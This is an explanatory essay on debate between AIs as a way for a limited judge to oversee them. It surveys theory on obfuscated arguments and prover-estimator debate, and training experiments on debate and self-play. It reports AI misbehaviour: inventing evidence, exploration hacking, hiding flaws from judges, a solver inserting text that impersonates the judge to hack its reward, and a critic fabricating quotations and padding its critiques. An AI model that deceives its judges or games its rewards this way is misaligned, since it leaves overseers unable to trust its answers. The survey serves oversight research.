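A contest between two AIs improves answers only if the truth has some advantage in it. When Chen and colleagues made AIs defend assigned answers, the AIs invented evidence and overstated their case. Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 debate game, the original form of judged debate, to give the truth an advantage. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Later researchers proved that it holds under certain conditions, but others found a kind of lie that is very hard to refute.

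### The rules of the game

The two AIs can make only a fixed number of short statements before the judge picks a winner. Neither has to lie, because nobody assigns them sides as in a school debate, and both can give the same answer and compete to support it best. An AI loses if one of its points is refuted, even if it made five good ones, or if it abandons its answer. In the holiday example, the AI that recommended Alaska could not respond to Bali by switching to Hawaii, because Bali would already have beaten Alaska. These rules keep the debate on a single line of argument, so it can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

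Suppose a bakery with eight shops wants to know how many loaves it sold last week, and the judge has time to read the till record of only one shop. Both AIs have read all eight records. X says the total is 4,000, and Y says it is 3,900. Y asks X to split the total between shops 1 to 4 and shops 5 to 8, disputes the half that is wrong, and asks X to split that half again.

| Shops | X's figures | True figures | Y disputes |
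|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 4,000 | 3,900 | the total |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 2,100 and 1,900 | 2,100 and 1,800 | shops 5–8 |
| 5–6 and 7–8 | 900 and 1,000 | 900 and 900 | shops 7–8 |
| 7 and 8 | 500 and 500 | 500 and 400 | shop 8 |

The judge checks that each pair of figures adds up to the disputed figure before it, reads the record for shop 8, and rules for Y. X could choose where to put the extra 100 loaves, but it had to put them somewhere, because two correct halves would have added up to a correct total. If X had told the truth, any branch Y followed would have ended at a correct record. A chain of 1,024 shops would need only ten splits, and a chain of a million would need about 20.

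Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting prime numbers. To count the primes below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, the AIs would need about 100 splits. The judge would only have to do some arithmetic and test whether one number is prime. Arguments in words can work the same way when a claim rests on subclaims, which rest on others. Both AIs know the whole tree of claims, but the judge sees only one branch.

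### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve, gives a way to measure how far this can go. A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, if the steps grow as the cube of the length, a question twice as long takes about eight times as many steps. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time and worked out which questions it could settle with help.

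With one AI and no opponent, this judge can settle the questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a giant sudoku has a solution. Finding one may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is quick.

A debate lets the judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A written proof would need a response to every move the opponent might make, which could be far too much to read. But two perfect players can play the game in front of the judge, as in the example of Go.

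In symbols, X has a winning argument if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, the x's are the statements, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that X wins. The formula reads: there is an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts X's answer. A single statement gives NP. Letting the number of statements grow polynomially with the length of the question gives PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger.

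The theorem assumes that each AI finds the best possible statement at every turn, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained AIs to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also warn that if X opens with a falsehood the human judge already believes, Y may be unable to correct it, because the refutation could depend on a premise that both AIs accept and the judge does not. They think debate works well above some level of judging ability, but they did not know whether humans are above it. Experiments with weaker judges have since tested this.

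The judge may also struggle to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One AI says a lemma is wrong, and the other says it follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The AIs would have to keep arguing until they disagreed about a single inference simple enough for the judge to check its logic without understanding all its terms.

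Even with a good judge, training has to bring the AIs close to optimal play. The hope is that it leads to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own) where both AIs are truthful. *AI safety via debate* proposed this without proving it. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the earlier paper mentions the zero-sum payoff only briefly and does not analyse the game formally. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also raises the practical problem of exploration hacking, where an AI might avoid trying certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them and humans never learn of them.

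### The first experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could not lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose to reveal misleading pixels.

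| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest player's win rate when the liar can change digits | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Honest player's win rate when the liar must name one digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The last row is a demanding test because the honest player won only if it beat all nine possible lies about a picture. The honest player scored much higher when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, for the same reason that X had to stand by its figure of 4,000 loaves. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest player could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

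The players used a search program instead of learned strategies. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated optimal play. The experiment shows that choosing evidence honestly can beat choosing it dishonestly when the evidence itself is reliable. But the pictures were small, so the experiment included nothing like a long argument.

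Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game with people, in which a judge decided whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If the honest debater says a small area is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater can then point out that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

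### Flaws that neither side can find

Y won the argument about the bakery because it knew which half of X's figures was wrong. Suppose instead that Y knows only how much flour the bakery used, which is enough for at most 3,900 loaves. It can tell that X's total is false but not which shop X exaggerated. If Y guesses which half is wrong at each split, it reaches the false figure one time in eight. With a million shops it has almost no chance, and the judge usually sees Y attack a figure that is right.

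Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran into this problem with human debaters and judges, using questions about physics. Dishonest debaters first found simpler tricks, which the researchers were able to fix. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The fix was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement. The copy does not know where the debate went next, so it cannot adjust its story. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy. But the researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can efficiently locate.

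One of their illustrations uses prime factors. Suppose N is a number of about 600 digits, made by multiplying two large primes. Y says that N is not prime, and it can prove this with a quick test that does not find the factors. X says that N is prime and offers an argument in two parts, for some well-chosen number M:

- no prime below M divides N;
- no prime from M up to the square root of N divides N.

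If both claims were true, N would be prime, so one must be false. Y knows this but doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor, and factoring such numbers is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty. X doesn't know where the flaw is either, and doesn't need to. It splits each range again, and after 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 ranges, only one of which contains a factor. Whichever range the debate ends on, X's claim that it contains no factor is almost certainly true.

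Y's quick test needs a proof that it is reliable, and X can likewise claim that some step in that proof must be wrong, though it can't say which. The judge now has two long arguments, an honest one that is correct at every step and a dishonest one that is correct at almost every step. Each AI says that the other's argument contains an error but can't locate it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because Y could explain to the judge why looking for factors is so much harder than checking a proof. Their physics arguments contained no such clue. To build an argument like those, a debater defending a false answer F picks a related claim A with an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise the first is. A slightly more elaborate version of this step splits each assertion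 in two again, still leaving exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks ten of them finds the false one about 1% of the time. A judge with the resources to check nearly all of them would not need a debate, since each AI could write out its whole argument for inspection.

This undoes most of the gain from the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano had extended that theorem to a class even larger than PSPACE, but still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA resembles NP, except that the judge may use random numbers to check the proof and accepts a small chance of error. The argument therefore has to be short enough to write down in full.

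The problem is most serious for what experts know from experience. A physicist may be 90% sure of an answer because an approach feels right after hundreds of similar problems. An argument that a layperson could check step by step may be very long and have little to do with how the physicist reached the answer, and the physicist might not notice a mistake in it. Trained AIs probably have a lot of this kind of knowledge.

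Making the AIs equally strong does not solve this. In the discussion under *Debate update*, a reader summarized the finding as saying that an expert can generally construct a flawed argument for a false claim in which an equally competent expert can't find the flaw. The respondent agreed, and added that the argument only has to look innocent to the judge. Y may well suspect a trick but be unable to show the judge why. But nobody had systematically given the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws, and all of the physics examples came from one small project. It is still unclear how often AIs would produce such arguments. Irving has since commented that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect the problem.

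### When the honest side can run the calculation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge.

The simplest version extends the bakery example to any computer program. Suppose a program takes a million steps to answer yes or no. X says the answer is yes and states what the program's memory contains halfway through. Y runs the program, compares its memory with X's account, and asks about the half in which that account goes wrong. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Y can always find the error because it has the correct memory contents at every point where X might cheat.

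The full result covers any problem that a program can solve in T steps, even if the program makes random choices. The task can include human judgement, even if that judgement is noisy. The honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, which is about 20 million times some constant when T is one million. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. The honest debater wins significantly more often than not, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

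*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines the corresponding game so that the first player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the second player's is one minus that probability. An AI arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff with a realistic amount of computing. This gives training by self-play a sounder justification than the 2018 theorem did.

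This result is stronger than the proposal needs in one respect, because it allows the honest AI to be weaker than its opponent. But the honest AI must be able to carry out a step-by-step procedure that leads to the right answer. A physicist's hunch isn't such a procedure, and neither is whatever a trained model does internally to recognise a good business plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore listed obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

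### When the honest side can only estimate

The same three researchers returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In earlier versions of the game, Y lost if it could not point to X's mistake. In this version, X, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and Y, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Y can therefore express a general suspicion without locating the error.

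Suppose, to simplify the actual protocol, that X's answer depends on 1,000 independent steps, all of which have to be right. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound (0.9999^1000). If each is 99.9% likely, the chance falls to 37%. Y could hardly justify choosing one per-step estimate over the other, yet the verdict depends on which one it picks.

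Now suppose X uses six independent tests to argue that a piece of software works. Each test would miss a serious fault 30% of the time, so all six would miss it about 0.07% of the time (0.3^6). If Y thinks 40% is more realistic, the figure rises to only 0.4%. This argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The protocol requires X to find a stable argument.

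The first guarantee is that a prover with a correct and stable argument can always beat a dishonest estimator. The second is that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one with an obfuscated argument, and needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. This second guarantee fits quite closely with the proposal's requirement that the two AIs be equally capable. X can no longer expect to win by hiding a flaw among thousands of steps, because Y's small doubts add up.

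Under this protocol, the judge will also reject some true answers. If X is right but its only argument is a fragile chain of 1,000 steps, it loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as erring on the side of safety, and notes that X needs only one stable argument, which training should encourage it to look for. Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this sense, though a program such as Lean can check them without a debate. A stable argument may not exist for a new drug or an economic policy, or X may not know one. Irving, commenting on the work, lists further requirements, including that the prover must know how to answer the subclaims correctly. So this protocol gets around obfuscation for one class of arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions such arguments can settle.

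### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at a conference called ILIAD III, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Irving was by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. According to the *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs, and raised or lowered a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AIs far smarter than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

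Their published positions help explain the gap. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, rejects the case for adding more AIs. Irving and his collaborators divide the problem into parts and try to solve them separately. The alignment team at UK AISI, where Irving worked before Resolution, thinks debate could reward superhuman systems correctly given three things it still needs: assurance that AIs are not holding back during training, a way around obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

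The theorems do not decide between them, because they establish what an honest debater can win under certain rules, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about what human institutions can manage. UK AISI's own team did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis, and its plan assumes a system that is "not extremely superhuman". Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the hardest case while debate still helps with systems somewhat more capable than people.

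### Peers who call a human only for deadlocks

The method of narrowing a dispute transfers well to the proposal. Before calling a human, X and Y can split their disagreement until they reach one claim, which the human can check instead of the whole design. This helps only when the claim has a right answer. The clothing shop's question of whether to lose a sale or break a promise was also narrow, but it was a matter of preference, so none of the proofs apply to it.

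The incentive to be honest carries over less well. In the original game, a judge could rule on every exchange, even when both AIs gave the same answer. If a human sees only deadlocks, an AI can avoid judgement by getting its opponent to agree. Had Y accepted the figure of 4,000 loaves, nobody would have checked a till. Someone therefore has to judge some of the settled exchanges too. Suppose X earns one point when a false answer stands and loses nine when a judge catches it. Lying then lowers X's expected score only if the judge catches more than one lie in ten. A model that predicts human verdicts could do much of this judging with little human effort. Irving and colleagues argued that it could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

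The guarantees also assume that the AIs have learned to play the game well. When a programmer asks Claude and Codex to review each other's code, they may not have trained on a game in which honest objections win. Telling them to find faults does not create the same incentive, so the proofs give little reason to expect honesty from them.

The rule against changing answers also conflicts with the hope for better ones. In the 2018 game, an AI that changes its answer loses. That makes sense for perfect players, who have nothing to learn from each other, and it helps keep the debate short. But the designers of the clothing shop's software each gave up part of their own plan, and the result was better than either plan. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, too, AIs that were free to concede points did much better than those that had to win. One could let X and Y revise their answers freely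 at first and apply the strict rules only to what remains in dispute, but none of the theorems cover that combination. They show how a judge can reach the right answer when an honest AI already knows it or can work it out, and they give no reason to expect the pair to discover anything new.

Obfuscated arguments would probably be common among the disputes that reach the human. Two peers can settle most ordinary errors themselves, since one can point to the mistake. They are more likely to get stuck when X presents a long argument and Y thinks it is wrong but cannot say where. The human is then in no better position to find the flaw.

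Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They wanted the judge to reward an AI that admits ignorance if it can defend the admission. Suppose the debate can cover only 100 moves of a board game, and X says the game will take longer than that to decide. Y then plays to win quickly, and X plays to delay. If Y has not won after 100 moves, X was right that the debate could not settle the question.

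Prover-estimator debate leads to a stricter rule, in which a long and fragile argument fails unless its author can find a more stable one. A human could apply the same rule to deadlocks and reject any claim that X cannot support with a stable argument. This would protect the human from many clever falsehoods, but it could also exclude some of the pair's most original work, since the first argument for a new idea is often long and fragile.

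## Does training AIs against each other make them more capable?

Training AIs against each other changes the models themselves, so what they learn can help them answer later questions without an opponent. A debate between AIs that are already trained can improve only the answer they are working on. AlphaZero mastered Go by training against itself. For language models, the gains have been smaller and depend heavily on who decides the winner.

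### What an opponent can teach

Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts. If a model always wins or always loses, every attempt earns the same reward, and training has no reason to favour one kind of behaviour over another. Suppose a win earns one point and a loss earns none, and the model wins with probability p. The variance of its reward, which measures how much the attempts differ, is

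p(1 − p).

If a model wins with probability p, the variance of its win-or-loss result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model wins half the time, 0.09 when it wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. Against an equally strong opponent, p is near one half, and it stays there if both sides improve together.

An opponent rewarded for winning also has a reason to return to any position the model handles badly, whereas a fixed set of exercises covers only what its author thought of. The opponent has to keep learning too, because a model can beat an unchanging opponent just by learning its habits.

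*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a simple negotiation game, with one model playing both sides and the rules deciding each winner. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions, improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had practised no such problems. Training it to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%, and training it against fixed opponents failed. The researchers found that the model used habits from the games in its mathematics, such as going through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

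The model played both sides of each game, and one side can have an advantage. The first player in noughts and crosses does, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average result for the same side of the same game. Without this correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions and improved by only two points.

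Models from different developers can also find one another's weaknesses. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) revived the format of a 1535 contest in which the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Each of 19 leading models wrote 30 problems and attempted all the others'. Of the problems written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 27.6% stumped at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems.

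In Xu and colleagues' contest, GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, so two AIs that are equally good at a task may not be equally good at exposing each other's mistakes. Most of the models found it hard to write difficult problems, and 39% of the valid problems didn't stump any opponent. One weakness in the design is that GPT-5.4 checked the disputed problems while also competing. The contest was used to rank the models, not to train them, so we don't know whether they would have learned anything from the problems they failed to solve.

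### When the judge makes mistakes

In Go, the score is the same however confident the players sound. On an open question, training rewards whatever the judge accepts.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered, which left more wrong answers for the judge to accept. If 80% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts 90% of those, 72% of all answers are wrongly accepted. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the judge overstated the model's accuracy by only about nine points.

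Other models missed the same errors. Zhou's panel of three judges from different developers accepted an answer only when all three agreed, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou merely told it to redo the calculation. But committing first requires a judge that can solve the problem, so it gives little protection on the hard questions for which anyone would want two highly capable AIs.

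Using a judge that reasons before deciding doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against such judges learned to write deceptive answers that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used test.

Zhou's judge heard from only one side. An opponent has an incentive to tell the judge what is wrong with an answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success in training models to do this. The researchers trained a model based on Llama3-8B to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of the stories that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers found no such improvement from training for consultancy,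 in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

Much of debate's advantage came from the judge reading both sides. Most of the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared when the judge read two opposing arguments written independently. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater its answer, so their study could show that the judge made better decisions, but not that debating had made the model better at finding answers.

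### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether training AIs against each other makes them more capable. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

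The larger model played two roles. As "Alice" it solved a problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. Both could reason privately first. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The game was constant-sum because the two rewards always added up to 1. In a longer version, Alice wrote a rebuttal before the judge voted.

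The true answers played no part in these rewards, but the researchers used them to find out how well the judge was doing. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 5 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.76. If Alice then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The share it accepts would rise from 70% to 93% with no improvement in the mathematics, and the MCC would fall to 0.33.

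Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. MCC also falls when the judge becomes too harsh, so it detects tricks by Bob as well as by Alice.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers shows roughly what the model could achieve with a judge that never erred. Without a critic, the fallible judge cost it 4.7 points, and debate won back 2.1 of them:

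(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

Recovering 45% of the gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the whole gap is under five points. The 45% is also uncertain. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run, and the plausible range for the debate result extends down to 73.7%, which would cut the recovered share to about 23%. The researchers also acknowledge that they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

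They attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off close to its peak. On questions with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that keeps its gains has value beyond the two extra points.

The transcripts show some of what the critic, Bob, prevented. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the same tricks.

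One drawback of training on true answers was that the model's reward on its practice problems rose far above its reward on new ones. With an AI judge, the two stayed closer together. Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why. One worrying explanation they offer is that a trick that fools a judge may work on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

The rebuttal brought no advantage with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge was weakened. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Accuracy then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy after training with the weakened judge was almost as high as with the normal judge and a critique alone.

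In a further test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as before, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. If an AI had acquired a harmful goal during its earlier training, this training might not remove it as easily.

After training, the team keeps only Alice's first answer. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the facts. Bob may even lie, as long as Alice's answers improve. Adversarial dialogue needs more than this, because X and Y would still be arguing when a person used their work, and that person would have to rely on what both said.

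### The critic's own tricks

Bob did not become an honest critic. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. But Bob earned points only when the judge voted against Alice, and by the end rarely conceded. Some of the later objections usefully pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

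The most damaging trick was writing longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and because the judge was biased towards long text, Bob won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, as the formula for variance would lead us to expect. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, r is close to zero for every solution, so training can't favor the better ones. Bob also had the advantage of going second, because Alice had to write a solution that could withstand any attack, while Bob could design an attack for that particular solution.

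The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward for exceeding them. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Under these limits, Bob cannot explain a subtle error in full, even when an explanation would help the judge. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since the errors that two strong AIs most need to discuss may well take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that unless designers restrict the players, debate training will probably lead them to hack the judge.

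The judge also limited what Bob could learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and Bob learned to do it. When they instead rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, Bob improved slowly. They suspect the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result than Kenton and colleagues from a similar experiment. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

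The solver could still learn from a judge that the critic was fooling, because training depends on how the rewards for different solutions compare. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but only 30% and 10% after the critic has learned to fool it. The judge now rejects most right solutions, yet a right solution still earns three times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still pushes the solver to improve.

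Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the difference mainly to how well the model could already do the task before training. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of problems, which it could already solve and judge almost perfectly. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind study, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. This explanation is plausible, because a critic with few real errors left to find can gain more by inventing them. But the DeepMind study also used more capable models, harder problems and more thorough training, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

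### Does the critic have to learn?

Training a critic alongside the solver is slower and more complicated than training the solver alone, but in preliminary runs at DeepMind, debate against a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without one. Allowing draws did not help either, which is discouraging for the proposal because a draw is the most natural way to build deadlocks into the training game.

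Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training and found less need for a trained critic. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then favoured the solutions that did best with the judge, much as training would. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On some problems, favouring these solutions reduced accuracy. Adding a critic generally helped, but picking the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

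Both results could be right. Choosing among 50 solutions can only bring out tricks that the model already uses occasionally, which an ordinary critic may be able to expose. Long training can produce new tricks, and a critic may learn to counter those only by training against them. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a benefit might appear under more pressure. It also ran Sonnet without private reasoning to save money. Critics sometimes raised and withdrew several objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

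Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, are among the few to have trained the two sides as separate models, although both began as copies of the same one. They tested prover-estimator debate, the method designed to get around obfuscated arguments, on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that the theory rewards and those that training can find, and they don't think the model's small size fully explains the failure. But it had only about one billion parameters, and even before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Their result shows that a theorem about ideal players may not describe trained ones, but it is weak evidence of how highly capable AIs would behave.

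### Questions without an answer key

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), reports that most research on self-play for language models deals with areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They also tested how easily length, formatting and tone mislead AI judges. On 150 examples chosen for this purpose, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better answer 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task, it was right 75% of the time.

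*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a training game that uses three copies of a model. The challenger reads a document and sets a task based on it, such as writing a plan or a long answer. The solver has to search for the information it needs. The third copy, which is not trained, writes a rubric from the document and grades the solver's work. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score, p, is one half, where p(1 − p) is largest.

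After three rounds, three small models had gained between 5.4 and 10.4 points on average across eight tests of open-ended work, about as much as they gained from training on roughly 9,000 ready-made tasks. The challenger had to keep learning for this to work. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training it after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained only another 0.8 points instead of 3.4, because the tasks became too easy. The solver also learned to win by writing longer answers, as Bob had. When long answers weren't penalized, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 37.7 to 32.8.

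*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also used rubrics that the model wrote itself, and reports gains in answering health questions, creative writing and following instructions. These results show that a model can improve through self-play without an answer key. In *SCOPE*, though, the document partly served as an answer key, since it gave the judge facts that the solver had to find. The challenger only set tasks and never argued with the solver's answers.

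*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a dialogue. AI agents with different outlooks, including an indigenous rights activist and a technology enthusiast, discussed questions that have no single right answer. Between discussions, they reflected on what the others had said and rewrote parts of their own instructions. The models' weights did not change, so they learned only in a loose sense. When judges compared answers in pairs, agents that had revised their instructions beat agents that had not.

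Bailey avoided telling the agents to win so as not to encourage bluffs and empty rhetoric. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that AIs do better when they are free to concede. But the comparisons rely on a judge's opinion, so the winning answers may have been wiser or may just have looked more thorough.

### Two separate peers

Nearly all of this training pits one model against itself, so both sides share most of their blind spots, and the model can run out of things to learn from its own output. Yu and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on its own answers. Further rounds helped little or made the model worse, probably because its mistakes accumulated in the training data.

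A peer from another developer might keep the process going, since *MathDuels* shows that strong new models can write problems that the previous best models fail to solve. But training the two models together would be harder than self-play. If X improved faster than Y, X would soon win almost every contest, and the rewards would vary too little for either to learn much. Designers would have to keep restoring the balance, as the DeepMind team did with its word limits.

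No study here shows that training AIs to argue makes them more capable than training them on true answers. In the DeepMind experiment, the gains from debate levelled off below those from true answers, and the team does not know why. *SPIRAL* is a partial exception, though it used games rather than argument. Liu and colleagues found that the games helped even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. But those games, like AlphaZero's, had rules that determined the winner.

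For a business plan or a scientific theory, there may be no correct answers to train on, so even a modest gain from debate would be valuable if someone could confirm it. Confirming it would require an assessor that is more capable than the judge used in training and that the AIs had not learned to please. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge, then having a more powerful AI that was not used in training assess the results.

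## How well can a weaker judge decide between two arguing AIs?

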